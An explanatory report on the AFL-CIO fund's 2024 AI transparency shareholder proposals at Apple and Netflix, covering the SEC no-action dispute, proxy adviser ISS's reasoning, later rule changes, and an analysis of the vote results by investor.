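# ISS and the AFL-CIO's 2024 AI transparency proposals at Apple and Netflix

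## What did the AFL-CIO ask for, and why did the SEC let it go to a vote?

The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO) is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. The AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, an investment fund that bears the federation's name, holds shares in large American companies. Before their 2024 annual meetings, the fund asked several of these companies to report publicly on how they use artificial intelligence (AI) and on any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. Apple tried to keep the request off its ballot, but the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, declined to support Apple. Shareholders voted the request down at Apple and later at Netflix. Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024)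 reports that it received 37.5 percent of votes cast (for plus against) at Apple and 43.3 percent at Netflix.

### How a proposal gets onto the ballot

Public companies in the United States must hold an annual meeting where shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on other business. Most shareholders vote in advance, using the proxy statement, a document in which the company describes each item and gives the board's advice on it. A shareholder who wants to add an item to the vote can submit a shareholder proposal. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include the proposal in its proxy statement if the shareholder meets certain conditions.

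The conditions for filing are fairly light. The proposal and its supporting argument can total up to 500 words, and the filer must have held a modest amount of stock for a minimum period. The AFL-CIO fund said it had owned at least $25,000 worth of Apple shares for at least a year, a tiny stake in one of the world's most valuable companies. Such proposals are advisory, so a majority vote at Apple would not have obliged the board to write the report, although Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously.

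A company that wants to leave out a proposal needs a ground for doing so. A law-firm article on Mondaq counts 13 substantive grounds in the rule, besides the procedural ones. Before relying on one of them, companies have typically asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say whether they agree that the company may omit the proposal. If they agree, they will not recommend enforcement action over the omission. The letter is informal and not binding, but companies value it. Shareholder Rights Group's *SEC No Action Statistics to May 1, 2024* (2024) reports that the staff granted roughly 68 percent of requests between November 2023 and May 2024. That figure combines all grounds for exclusion, so it is only a rough guide to Apple's chances.

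Segal Marco Advisors, an investment adviser, filed the proposals on the fund's behalf, and Maureen O'Brien, a senior vice president there, signed the letters. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two largest proxy advisers, research ballot items and recommend how to vote on them, but have no say over what reaches the ballot. They advise pension funds, asset managers and other institutions, many of which own shares in more companies than they could study on their own.

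### The two texts

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, has the full wording of both proposals in its shareholder proposal database, under the titles *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC* and *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC*. The two requests differ in one important respect.

| | Apple | Netflix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI | Report on AI in the company's business operations | Same |
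| Ethical guidelines | Disclose any that the company has adopted | Same |
| Board oversight | No request | Explain the board's role in overseeing AI |
| Publication | On the company's website | Same |
| Limits | Reasonable cost; no proprietary, privileged or contractually protected information | Same |

The AFL-CIO did not ask either company to adopt guidelines, stop using AI for anything, or spare any jobs. The word "any" also considerably softens the request, because a company with no ethical guidelines could comply on that point by admitting it had none.

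The supporting statements, which give the fund's arguments and are not part of what shareholders vote on, go much further. Both warn of bias in employment decisions, mass layoffs and facility closures as AI automates jobs, privacy breaches, and "deep fake" media that spread false information. Both also cite the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

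The fund added a financial argument to these social concerns. Hollywood's writers and performers had gone on strike in 2023, partly because they feared studios would use AI to copy or replace their work. The fund argued that ethical guidelines could help a company avoid such disputes and, in the Netflix version, lawsuits over copyrighted material. The demands closest to the unions' own interests came last. They were that AI systems should not be trained on copyrighted works, or on performers' voices and likenesses, without transparency, consent and payment, and that AI should not replace the creative work of professional writers.

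This part fits better in the Netflix statement, where the fund wrote that a report was especially important for entertainment companies, whose works are the basis of "our shared culture." Apple also produces films and television, but they are a small part of its business. The fund had drafted the Netflix text for entertainment companies in general, and it sent the same text, including the typing errors, to the Walt Disney Company in October 2023.

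### Apple's case for leaving it out

Apple based all its objections on Rule 14a-8(i)(7), the ordinary business exclusion, which lets a company omit proposals about its day-to-day operations. The SEC explained in a 1998 release that shareholders cannot practicably run a company from an annual meeting, so routine decisions belong to management and the board. A company can therefore exclude a proposal because of its subject or because it micromanages, meaning that it probes too deeply into complex matters that shareholders are poorly placed to judge. But the release made an exception to the subject test for proposals that touch routine business but focus on a social policy issue so significant that it "transcends" the day-to-day. Those can still go to a vote.

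Ronald Mueller of the law firm Gibson Dunn made Apple's case in a letter of October 23, 2023, which the SEC (2024) published with the fund's reply and the staff's answer. He first objected to the breadth of the request. He wrote that AI and machine learning were integral to "virtually every one" of Apple's products, including the Siri assistant and the feature that detects a car crash. A report on AI in Apple's business operations could therefore cover product research, the supply chain, financial planning, energy use in buildings, security and employee benefits. A footnote to a similar list said readers should not infer that Apple used AI in any of those areas. The staff had let companies omit requests for general reviews like this before. In 1993, they let Westinghouse Electric omit a request for a report on six years of operations at a loss-making subsidiary.

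Mueller then argued that AI was one more tool, and that choosing tools was management's job. The proposal did not define AI, but the White House document it cited used a definition broad enough to cover nearly any software that helps make a decision. Automation in that sense was decades old, and Mueller cited a 1988 press release in which John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, was already talking about "AI technologies." In 2014 the staff had let the utility PG&E omit a proposal that it offer analog electricity meters in place of "smart" ones. The AFL-CIO fund was asking for a description, not a change of equipment, but that distinction was not enough on its own, because in 2012 the staff had let AT&T omit a proposal that asked only for a report on the risks of technology that wasted electricity.

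The argument about ethics was weaker. SEC staff had long treated "general adherence to ethical business practices" as ordinary business, and in 2022 they let PayPal omit a proposal that its board compare the company's code of conduct with its operations. Mueller argued that the request for AI guidelines belonged in the same category. But PayPal's shareholder wanted an audit of behavior across the whole company, while the AFL-CIO fund wanted to see any guidelines the company had on one technology.

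Apple's argument about the workforce had support in the 1998 release, where the SEC named "management of the workforce" as a typical management task. Mueller wrote that discrimination and automation were long-standing problems that could arise with or without AI, and that Apple already had a conduct policy and a human rights policy to deal with them. Nine months earlier, in January 2023, the SEC staff had let Apple omit proposals about its return-to-office rules.

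Apple argued that the exception for significant policy issues did not cover the proposal. It conceded that some uses of AI raise such issues, but said the fund had asked about AI everywhere in the business and mentioned the troubling uses only in passing. Mueller cited Dominion Resources, an energy company that had asked in 2011 to omit a proposal about financing rooftop solar and wind power for its customers. SEC staff allowed the omission because they saw the proposal as one about the company's products and services that also touched on the environment.

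Apple's last objection was that the proposal would micromanage the company. It read the proposal as asking for information on "all the ways" it used AI, and argued that shareholders could not assess that information without detailed knowledge of its operations. It cited three 2022 decisions in which SEC staff let Deere, American Express and Verizon omit proposals asking them to publish all their employee training materials.

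These last two positions are hard to reconcile, since Apple was arguing that the request was both too general to raise any particular policy issue and too granular for shareholders to follow. The training-material decisions do little to resolve this, because those filers had asked for the complete contents of an identifiable set of documents, while the AFL-CIO fund had left the level of detail to Apple.

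### The reply and the staff's answer

O'Brien made that point in her reply of November 20, writing that the fund had deliberately left AI and the report's scope undefined so that the board would have full discretion over what to publish. She spent most of the reply, though, arguing that the ethical use of AI had become a significant policy issue in its own right.

Some of her evidence was thin. She noted that Collins Dictionary had made "AI" its word of the year, which shows little more than public attention, although that does bear on whether an issue counts as significant. She also cited congressional hearings, a database of nearly 1,200 AI incidents and controversies since 2009, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could expose 300 million jobs to automation. Her comparison with Apple's peers was more pointed. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and several others had published ethical guidelines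 for AI, and 15 companies had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on the technology. Apple had done neither, even though it said AI was in nearly everything it sold.

O'Brien cited the staff's refusal to let Amazon omit two proposals on facial recognition in 2019, and its refusal of a similar request from Alphabet, Google's parent company, over discriminatory algorithms in 2022. Those proposals concerned particular uses of AI, so they did not fully answer Apple's complaint about breadth. She answered the rest of it by matching each concern in the supporting statement to an issue that the staff had accepted before AI was involved. For layoffs, she cited a plant-closure proposal that the staff had refused to exclude at the chemical company DuPont in 2000. She had similar matches for employment discrimination, privacy and false information.

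She noted in a footnote to her letter that Rule 14a-8 has a separate ground for excluding a proposal when the company has already done substantially what it asks. If Apple's existing policies dealt with AI as well as Mueller implied, Apple could have tried that ground, but it did not.

The staff replied on January 3, 2024, that they could not agree with Apple, because they thought the request "transcends ordinary business matters" and does not try to micromanage the company. They gave no further reasoning, so outsiders cannot know which of O'Brien's arguments persuaded them, but the guidance they were applying explains much of the result.

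Before Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, issued in November 2021, the SEC staff had asked whether a policy issue was significant for the particular company that received the proposal. Cooley's *SEC Staff Legal Bulletin Makes Exclusion of Certain Shareholder Proposals More Challenging* (2021) explains that the staff would instead ask whether the issue had "a broad societal impact," regardless of its link to the company. If it did, the proposal transcended ordinary business. The bulletin's example was a proposal about the management of employees, the subject Apple was calling routine. Mueller's complaint that the fund's worries were not peculiar to Apple's business was therefore irrelevant. The bulletin also narrowed the micromanagement objection. Staff would look at how much detail a proposal demanded and whether it unduly limited the board's discretion, and they might take a reference to an established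 framework as a sign that investors could handle the subject. Both supporting statements referred to such a framework, the White House principles.

The SEC gave Disney the same answer, in the same words, on the same day. Disney's lawyers had followed Apple's arguments closely and added that using AI to make artistic works raises complex questions of copyright law, which Disney's legal department already handled. The SEC (2024) file shows that New York City pension funds co-filed the proposal with the AFL-CIO fund. It also contains O'Brien's second, sharper reply, in which she called the argument about the choice of technologies "a red herring" because the fund was not asking Disney to use or avoid any technology. She added that Disney's conduct code governed people, and AI was not a person. Disney later reached an agreement with the AFL-CIO.

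In April the SEC staff refused to let a third company, Paramount, omit an AI proposal, this one filed by New York City's pension funds alone (SEC, 2024). Paramount had argued that the request set no threshold of importance and covered routine uses of AI that raised none of the funds' concerns. Apple had made a similar argument about breadth, but less clearly. The staff did not seem to be favoring labor. ESG Dive reported that in the same week as its AI decision on Apple, the staff also refused to let the company omit proposals from two conservative groups, on app content and on human rights.

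Netflix seems never to have asked the SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal. The SEC's *2023-2024 No-Action Responses Issued Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* lists the season's requests by company, with entries for Apple, Disney and Paramount but none for Netflix. A request would probably have failed once the staff had rejected Disney's objections to the identical resolution.

### How the route has narrowed

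Thirteen months later, in February 2025, the SEC staff withdrew Bulletin 14L and issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M (LaMothe, 2025). A policy issue now has to be significant to the individual company, however much it matters to society. The new bulletin also restored the older guidance on micromanagement that 14L had rescinded.

On November 17, 2025, the SEC (2025) said its staff would not respond to most exclusion requests that season, citing the backlog after a long government shutdown and the amount of guidance already available. Gibson Dunn, which had written Apple's letter, told clients in *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025) that the policy covered every ground except Rule 14a-8(i)(1), which concerns proposals that are improper under state law. In August 2026 the staff made the change permanent. Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To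 Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids* reported that the agency's chairman had by then said that none of the "dire predictions" about the season had come true.

A month later, on September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. Its main reason, given in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. It also argues that a federal rule has held back the development of state law. For now there is little state law to take the rule's place, and the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* points out that no state requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals. The rescission is not final, and McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) supplied investors with arguments against it for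 their visits to Congress on December 1.

The 2024 proposal, as worded, would probably survive today. Bulletin 14M calls for a link between the issue and the company, and Apple provided one when it wrote that AI was integral to nearly all its products. The request prescribes no method, metric or deadline, so a micromanagement objection would have little basis. The Netflix version looks safer than the Apple one, because a studio's use of AI in creative work is central to its business and was an issue in the 2023 strikes. Much of the Apple statement concerns screenwriters and election deepfakes, so Apple would have a better chance than in 2024 of arguing that these are society's problems more than its own.

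The larger change is that Apple would now decide for itself whether it could omit the proposal. In 2023 it asked the SEC staff to agree that it could, and they did not. Since Apple wanted the proposal off the ballot then, it would quite likely leave it off now. The fund could sue, and shareholders have won such cases before. In *Lovenheim v. Iroquois Brands* (1985), a federal court temporarily barred a company from omitting a proposal about a product line that made up 0.05 percent of its assets. But a lawsuit is expensive for an advisory vote, and if the SEC does rescind Rule 14a-8, the fund will no longer have a federal rule to sue under.

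## What did ISS recommend, and on what reasoning?

ISS advised its clients to vote for the Apple proposal. Benzinga's *Proxy Advisory Group ISS Recommends Apple Shareholders Vote For Shareholder Proposal* (2024) reported this on February 7, three weeks before Apple's annual meeting, citing Reuters. Glass Lewis also recommended voting for it, according to Board Agenda, so the two largest proxy advisers both disagreed with Apple's board.

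ISS's advice on the Netflix proposal does not seem to be public. The best survey of the period is *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, by Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien (2024), three consultants at FTI Consulting. They counted 23 AI proposals at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024, of which 20 went to a vote. They confirm that Glass Lewis supported the Netflix proposal, but they knew ISS's position on only seven of the 20. ISS supported six of those and opposed one, at Microsoft, so either it supported the Netflix proposal or the consultants did not know its position.

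ISS more likely supported the Netflix proposal than opposed it, though this is a guess. It had backed a very similar request at Apple a few months earlier, and 43.3 percent would be a surprisingly high vote for a proposal that ISS opposed.

### ISS's reasons at Apple

ISS writes its reports for paying clients, so outsiders know its reasons mainly from extracts in the press. Shortly before Apple's meeting, the Financial Times quoted ISS as finding that Apple's existing guidelines did not "specifically identify the potential risks" of using AI. Because Apple disclosed so little, ISS was concerned about "shareholders' ability to properly evaluate the risks."

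In the quoted passages, ISS argued only that investors could not tell how much risk they were carrying. It did not accuse Apple of using AI badly or call for new rules on it. The AFL-CIO fund had written at length about layoffs, deepfakes and screenwriters, but a client could follow ISS's advice without agreeing with the fund on any of these subjects.

Some investors published their reasons in the PRI database, and two gave reasons much like ISS's. The asset manager Anima wrote that Apple's lack of disclosure "limits shareholders' ability to evaluate the risks associated with the use of AI," which is nearly ISS's wording, and that shareholders could not judge what Apple might be doing to reduce those risks. Candriam, another asset manager, wrote that Apple's guidelines broadly covered the social topics in the proposal but did not specifically mention the harm AI could do. It added that some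 of Apple's peers had committed to mitigating AI risks.

Anima and Candriam may both have been working from ISS's report. If so, ISS's reasoning probably included the comparison with peers too. But neither firm credits ISS, so these arguments can be attributed only to Anima and Candriam.

### The test in ISS's voting policy

ISS also publishes the policy behind its standard recommendations, which it calls its benchmark policy. The US version seems to have had no rule specific to AI in 2024, so the general test for social and environmental proposals would have applied. Under that test, ISS decides case by case, looking mainly at whether a proposal is likely to protect or increase shareholder value. It considers:

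- whether the company has already dealt with the issue adequately and, for a disclosure request, whether shareholders can already find enough information;
- how the company's approach compares with normal practice in its industry;
- whether the company has faced significant controversies, fines or lawsuits over the issue;
- whether the request is unduly burdensome or too prescriptive;
- whether the disclosure would reveal confidential information and put the company at a competitive disadvantage;
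- whether legislation or regulation would be a better way to handle the issue.

ISS does not assign weights to these factors, so it has a lot of discretion in applying them. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, had an AI model apply ISS's guidelines to shareholder proposals, and the model's recommendations matched ISS's in 75 percent of cases. Inferences about ISS's reasoning from its policy are therefore likely to be wrong fairly often.

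### Applying the test to Apple

Apple could point to some existing disclosure. In its proxy statement, Apple (2024) described working with speakers of African American Vernacular English to improve Siri's speech recognition. It also acknowledged that facial recognition algorithms had produced different error rates for different demographic groups, and said it had recruited a representative range of volunteers when developing Face ID. A privacy committee that included its head of machine learning and AI strategy set company-wide standards, and the board received regular updates on AI.

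Apple did identify a risk in its Face ID example, so ISS's criticism was a little harsh. But Apple's examples came from a few products, and an investor could not learn from them whether Apple used AI in hiring, for instance, or what uses it had ruled out. Apple also told shareholders that directors heard about AI, but not what they did about it.

The comparison with peers was worse for Apple. Several of its large competitors had published ethical guidelines for AI, as the fund had told the SEC. Legal & General Investment Management (LGIM), Apple's tenth-largest shareholder, made the same complaint. City AM's *Legal and General hits out at Apple’s plan* quotes LGIM as saying that Apple disclosed very little about how it managed AI risks and no principles for using the technology, which put it "behind its peers." The Financial Times reported that LGIM had raised this with Apple directly and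 that Apple had made no commitment to disclose more.

The fund's case was weak on controversy. Apple correctly told shareholders that the fund had not identified any specific use of AI at Apple that raised concerns. The fund's examples were about what AI might do, or about the film industry.

Apple mainly objected that the request was too broad, which relates to ISS's question about undue burden. As in its letter to the SEC, Apple said that a report could cover virtually every product and every part of its operations. The fund had left the level of detail to Apple, which could have described its main uses of AI in a few pages, so the objection is less serious than it would be if the fund had asked for an inventory. But Apple could also have met such a loose request with generalities, leaving investors about as uninformed as before.

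Apple's warning about competitive harm was even weaker, because the proposal allowed the company to leave out proprietary information. Apple itself would have decided whether that exception covered any strategic plans that were sensitive but not clearly proprietary.

Overall, the test favors the proposal at Apple, mostly because of the company's limited disclosure and the comparison with its peers. ISS also gave limited disclosure as its reason.

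### Applying the test to Netflix

Netflix had a better answer on existing disclosure, though part of it supported the fund's case. According to Netflix's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), a team led by the chief technology officer advised the company on AI, management regularly updated the board, and there were "internal guidelines on the use of certain AI tools." The fund had asked Netflix to publish any ethical guidelines it had adopted, and Netflix was now telling shareholders that it had guidelines but would not publish them. The guidelines may have covered security or copyright more than ethics, but shareholders could not tell.

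The fund had also asked Netflix to explain the board's role. Netflix reported that shareholders had raised this in meetings, and that it had told them the board regularly discussed generative AI. But when Netflix described how the board divides risk oversight, it assigned cybersecurity to the audit committee and did not mention AI.

Netflix's strongest argument was about its agreements with the Hollywood unions. The agreements were already public, included AI provisions that the unions had negotiated hard for, and required studios to keep meeting with the unions about the technology. A binding contract protects writers and performers better than a statement of ethical principles does. But the agreements covered people working on scripted live-action and animated productions. Netflix itself listed internal productivity, games and consumer products among the areas where companies use AI, and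 investors can't learn about AI use in those areas from a union contract for actors.

Practice among Netflix's peers was mixed, so Netflix stood out less than Apple did. Cavé and colleagues report that Disney and Comcast had promised more disclosure in return for the withdrawal of similar proposals, while Warner Bros. and Paramount let theirs go to a vote. The fund had a better case on controversy at Netflix than at Apple, because Netflix belonged to the studios' bargaining alliance, the target of the 2023 strikes.

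The Netflix board also called the proposal vague because it did not define AI, a term that could cover anything from office software to visual effects. That is true, but Netflix had written guidelines on AI tools and briefed its directors on AI, so it evidently had a working definition, which it could have stated at the start of the report. Netflix's objection about competitive harm was much the same as Apple's, and the same exemption for proprietary information answers most of it.

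The case for the proposal looks somewhat weaker at Netflix than at Apple on disclosure and peer comparisons, but stronger on how much the issue matters to the business. ISS could have supported or opposed the Netflix proposal under its policy, although its record on other AI proposals makes support more likely.

### The contrasts at Microsoft and Amazon

ISS opposed a similar proposal at Microsoft, which already disclosed a lot, and this is consistent with thin disclosure having decided its advice at Apple. The investment firm Arjuna Capital filed the proposal for Microsoft's December 2023 meeting, requesting an annual report on the risks of misinformation that people generate or spread using AI, including how well Microsoft's remedies were working. Katz and McIntosh (2024), in *Corporate Governance Update*, report that both ISS and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it because they considered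 Microsoft's disclosure and risk management sufficient.

The comparison is imperfect because Arjuna asked for more than the AFL-CIO fund did, and ISS might have disliked the request itself. We can check whether that was true of Glass Lewis. Katz and McIntosh describe Arjuna's proposals at several companies as identical. Cavé and colleagues list the companies besides Microsoft as Alphabet and Meta, and report that Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that went to a vote. The three it did not support were Microsoft's, one at Amazon and one other, so it must have supported Arjuna's proposal at Alphabet, Meta or both. Since Glass Lewis gave different advice on the same request, its reason probably lay in what the companies already disclosed. Too few of ISS's recommendations are public to run the same check on it.

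At Amazon, the AFL-CIO proposed a new board committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI, rather than a report. Glass Lewis opposed the proposal, and Cavé and colleagues suggest it could be seen as too prescriptive. Amazon had argued that its existing committees already oversaw these risks and that none of its peers had a committee solely for AI. The proposal won only 9.7 percent of the vote.

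Katz and McIntosh, who write for a law firm that advises corporate boards, give another reason for boards to resist such requests. Members of an AI committee would be publicly and individually accountable when oversight failed, so shareholders could target them in campaigns or lawsuits. Some investors would see that accountability as an advantage.

ISS's advice at Amazon and Netflix does not seem to be public. Cavé and colleagues knew of only one AI proposal that ISS had opposed, the one at Microsoft. The Amazon case therefore shows only that Glass Lewis distinguished between asking a board for information and telling it how to organize itself. ISS's policy contains the same distinction, but there is no evidence of how ISS applied it here.

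### Was the request premature?

Apple's board also argued that a dedicated AI report was premature while regulators around the world were still writing rules. Bowyer Research (2024), a conservative research firm, went much further in a filing that urged Apple's shareholders to vote no. It said the fund was demanding "too much self-regulation too soon." It argued that Apple's developers could not foresee how AI would evolve, so commitments made now might stop them from building good products later. Bowyer also objected to the fund's view that AI should not replace professional writers. It argued that doing work people used to do was the whole point of the technology, and that to comply, Apple would have to stop developing AI and even remove existing features.

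Bowyer was attacking the fund's supporting statement, which recommended an ethical framework and said that AI should not be used to create literary material. His criticism does not follow from the proposal shareholders were voting on, because Apple could have described its use of AI and published any guidelines it had without changing any product. The fund invited the criticism by attaching a union position on screenwriting to a request for disclosure.

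A weaker version of Bowyer's argument is sound. If Apple had reported that it had no ethical guidelines for AI, it would have come under pressure to adopt some, and the fund surely knew that. A shareholder who expected early guidelines to slow Apple down had a reason to vote no. But that is a prediction about what would happen after the report, and Apple's board would still have decided whether to adopt guidelines.

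Apple's point about timing also supports the proposal, because new rules were a risk to the company and investors wanted to know how well prepared it was. LGIM listed regulatory compliance among the AI risks that concerned it. Another shareholder, the asset manager Abrdn, told City AM that the disclosure could give investors "robust evidence of due diligence and safeguards" (*Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency*). Under its policy, ISS considers whether regulation would handle an issue better, and it still recommended the Apple proposal.

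### ISS's position since 2024

ISS returned to the subject in December 2025 with *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, a review by one of its researchers, Hong. It found that the number of social and environmental proposals on US ballots had dropped significantly in 2025, partly because of the SEC staff's stricter guidance, but the number of AI proposals had not. Average support for AI proposals had also fallen, though less than for social and environmental proposals in general, except for a small group of AI proposals about the environment.

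Hong also reported a concern that voluntary AI principles can be little more than marketing. Many institutional investors now want companies to follow recognized standards, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That is more than the AFL-CIO fund asked for in 2024, when it requested to see whatever guidelines a company had.

ISS has since made its benchmark policy less favorable to social and environmental proposals. For meetings from February 2026, it replaced a presumption of support on several common topics with case-by-case review. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) suggests that investor sentiment and political pressure on proxy advisers may explain the change. ISS would already have judged a request like the one at Apple case by case, so the change to its general test is more relevant here.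 According to Mondaq's *ISS announces 2026 benchmark proxy voting guidelines*, ISS now also considers whether a proposal addresses substantive matters that may affect shareholders' interests. The Apple proposal would probably meet this test on the grounds ISS gave in 2024, because being able to judge a company's risks is in investors' interest.

ISS supports AI proposals more firmly for clients who choose its separate sustainability policy. ISS's *2026 Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* adds a section on AI that recommends generally voting for reports and policies in line with internationally accepted frameworks. ISS says this puts its existing practice into writing. The risks listed in the section include bias, automation, privacy, misinformation and the use of intellectual property, which covers most of the AFL-CIO's concerns. The fund's 2024 proposals cited only the White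 House principles, so a filer today would do better to cite the OECD's international ones.

Glass Lewis plans a bigger change. DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025) reports that from 2027 Glass Lewis will stop basing its recommendations on a single house policy and instead offer a range of policies for clients with different views. Filers will then no longer be able to count on a single Glass Lewis recommendation reaching most of the firm's clients.

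## How did shareholders vote, and how much did ISS matter?

Shareholders rejected both proposals, but both won larger shares of the vote than all other AI proposals in the first half of 2024. Apple reported its count to the SEC after its February 28 meeting, and Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2024) gives the count from June 6. The AFL-CIO also filed the Netflix text at Warner Bros. Discovery, where shareholders voted on it on June 3, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024).

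| | For | Against | Abstained | Support, votes cast | Support, counting abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 3,333,209,334 | 5,549,219,868 | 251,058,705 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | 406,698,806 | 1,286,231,649 | 23,959,876 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| Netflix | 144,328,782 | 189,038,209 | 1,842,864 | 43.3% | 43.1% |

According to Apple's proxy statement, only votes for and against would count. Sources that report about 36 percent support at Apple probably included abstentions in the total, which gives 36.49 percent. Abstentions made the most difference at Apple, where the AI proposal drew more than twice as many as any other shareholder proposal on the ballot. Another 3.3 billion Apple shares belonged to brokerage customers who sent no voting instructions. Brokers cannot vote on shareholder proposals without instructions, so neither percentage includes those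 shares.

### The same request at other companies

The low vote at Warner is hard to explain. Warner was in the same industry as Netflix and had faced the same strikes, and Glass Lewis supported the proposal at both companies. Warner's shareholders were also willing to defy management. At the same meeting, they passed a shareholder proposal on the right to call special meetings with 52 percent of votes cast, and only 54 percent supported the executives' pay.

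The vote at Paramount is easier to explain. New York City's pension funds filed nearly the same request there, and PRI's *Paramount Global* records 2.43 percent support. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) attributes part of the gap between companies to share structures that give some holders extra voting power. Paramount has such a structure, and Cavé and colleagues note that one shareholder had 77 percent of the shares. If that shareholder voted against the proposal, support among the others would have been about 11 percent if they all voted, or about 13 percent if only three-quarters of their shares were voted. The dominant shareholder therefore explains much of the result, but the other holders do not seem to have been keen either.

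Support averaged 18.9 percent across the 13 AI votes that Cavé and colleagues list for the first half of 2024, and 15.0 percent without Apple and Netflix. These raw results include the votes of founders with special voting shares, who can easily outvote everyone else at companies such as Meta and Alphabet. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, a study for the research firm Morningstar, Stewart and Meng (2025) correct for this by excluding founders, executives, board members and strategic investors. They recalculated support for 15 AI proposals from December 2023 to February 2025.

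Counting only independent votes changes the ranking. Two proposals at Meta and two at Alphabet, on AI misinformation and on targeted advertising, take the top four places with between 46 and 54 percent. Netflix comes fifth and Apple sixth, with their results essentially unchanged. The AFL-CIO's request was popular, but it led in the raw figures partly because it was filed at companies without a controlling founder. Average independent support for the 15 proposals was 30 percent, compared with 16 percent for 400 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024.

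### Who voted which way

Three large European investors announced their support for the Apple proposal before the company's meeting. McSherry (2024) named Legal & General and Abrdn (now Aberdeen) in *Abrdn challenges Apple on artificial intelligence*. ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* also named Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and was Apple's eighth-largest shareholder. All three later backed the Netflix proposal.

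The three giants of index investing, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, voted against both. Some other managers switched between the two meetings, as the voting records that Stewart and Meng collected show:

| Manager | Apple | Netflix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Against | Against |
| J.P. Morgan | Against | Against |
| Geode (runs Fidelity's index funds) | Against | For |
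| Northern Trust | Abstained | For |
| Fidelity | For | For |
| PGIM | For | Against |
| Schroders | For | Against |
| Legal & General, Aberdeen, Norges | For | For |

Across all 15 proposals, support averaged 30 percent among the American managers in the study and 77 percent among the European ones. The gap was wider at Apple, where all 15 European managers voted for the proposal but only seven American managers did. Another 12 American managers voted against it, and Northern Trust abstained. At Netflix, nine American managers voted for the proposal and 11 against, and Schroders was the only European manager to vote no.

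These averages count every manager equally, however much stock it owns, so they are a poor guide to how many votes were behind each position. The largest American firms were among the least supportive. BlackRock backed one of the 15 proposals, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. But Fidelity, MFS and Principal, which are also American, each backed more than 70 percent of the proposals they voted on. Stewart and Meng suggest that American managers may see AI oversight as more financially important than many other social topics, because they supported the better-performing AI proposals slightly more often than comparable environmental and social ones (41 percent against 35). The evidence for this is weak, since the comparison includes only seven AI proposals.

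Investors' published reasons for their votes varied in detail. BlackRock said Apple already had policies that addressed the request, or was improving them. For Netflix, it gave a stock list of possible objections, including that the request was unclear or too prescriptive, without saying which applied. Schroders backed the Apple proposal because it said shareholders would benefit from knowing how the company managed AI risks. It then opposed the Netflix proposal because a report might reveal commercially sensitive information, although both proposals let the company leave out anything proprietary. Northern Trust abstained at Apple because it wanted to talk to the company first.

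Aberdeen gave the most detailed account. It had talked to both Apple and the filer, and it concluded that the proposal left Apple enough discretion. On the Netflix proposal, it also mentioned the strikes and the risk of copyright claims, the financial arguments the AFL-CIO fund had made.

Investment managers have some reason to care how unions see these votes, because union pension plans are potential clients. AFL-CIO (2025) included the AI request in its survey of "key votes," which sorts managers into tiers. A firm that voted on at least five of the surveyed proposals and scored 50 percent or less is in the bottom tier.

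The voting records do not explain the 19-point difference in support between Netflix and Warner. Among the managers in the study that voted at both companies, only Invesco and MFS backed the proposal at Netflix and opposed it at Warner, and PGIM and T. Rowe Price did the reverse. The difference must come mostly from how much stock each manager owned, or from shareholders outside the study.

### Apple without its largest opponents

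After the Apple vote, Stewart told ESG Investor that BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway probably had not backed the proposal. Since the three held about a fifth of the stock, nearly half of the other shareholders may have supported it.

The estimate of support among other shareholders depends heavily on turnout, meaning here the votes for and against as a share of all Apple shares. If every share voted, supporters had 37.5 of every 100 shares. If the three firms held 20 of the 62.5 opposing shares, support among the other 80 was 37.5 ÷ 80, or about 47 percent. If turnout was 75 percent and the firms still cast 20 opposing votes, supporters had about 28 of the remaining 55, or about 51 percent. Lower turnout raises the figure because the firms' 20 votes make up more of the total.

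Actual turnout was even lower. Apple's proxy statement lists 15,461,896,000 shares, and the 8.9 billion votes for and against represent 57.4 percent of them. Under the original assumption, support among the other voters was therefore nearly 58 percent.

We can also replace the assumed fifth with real holdings:

| Holders removed from the count | Their share of Apple | Support among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
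| An assumed fifth, all voting against | 20.0% | 57.6% |
| Vanguard and BlackRock | 14.9% | 50.7% |
| Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway | 20.8% | 58.9% |

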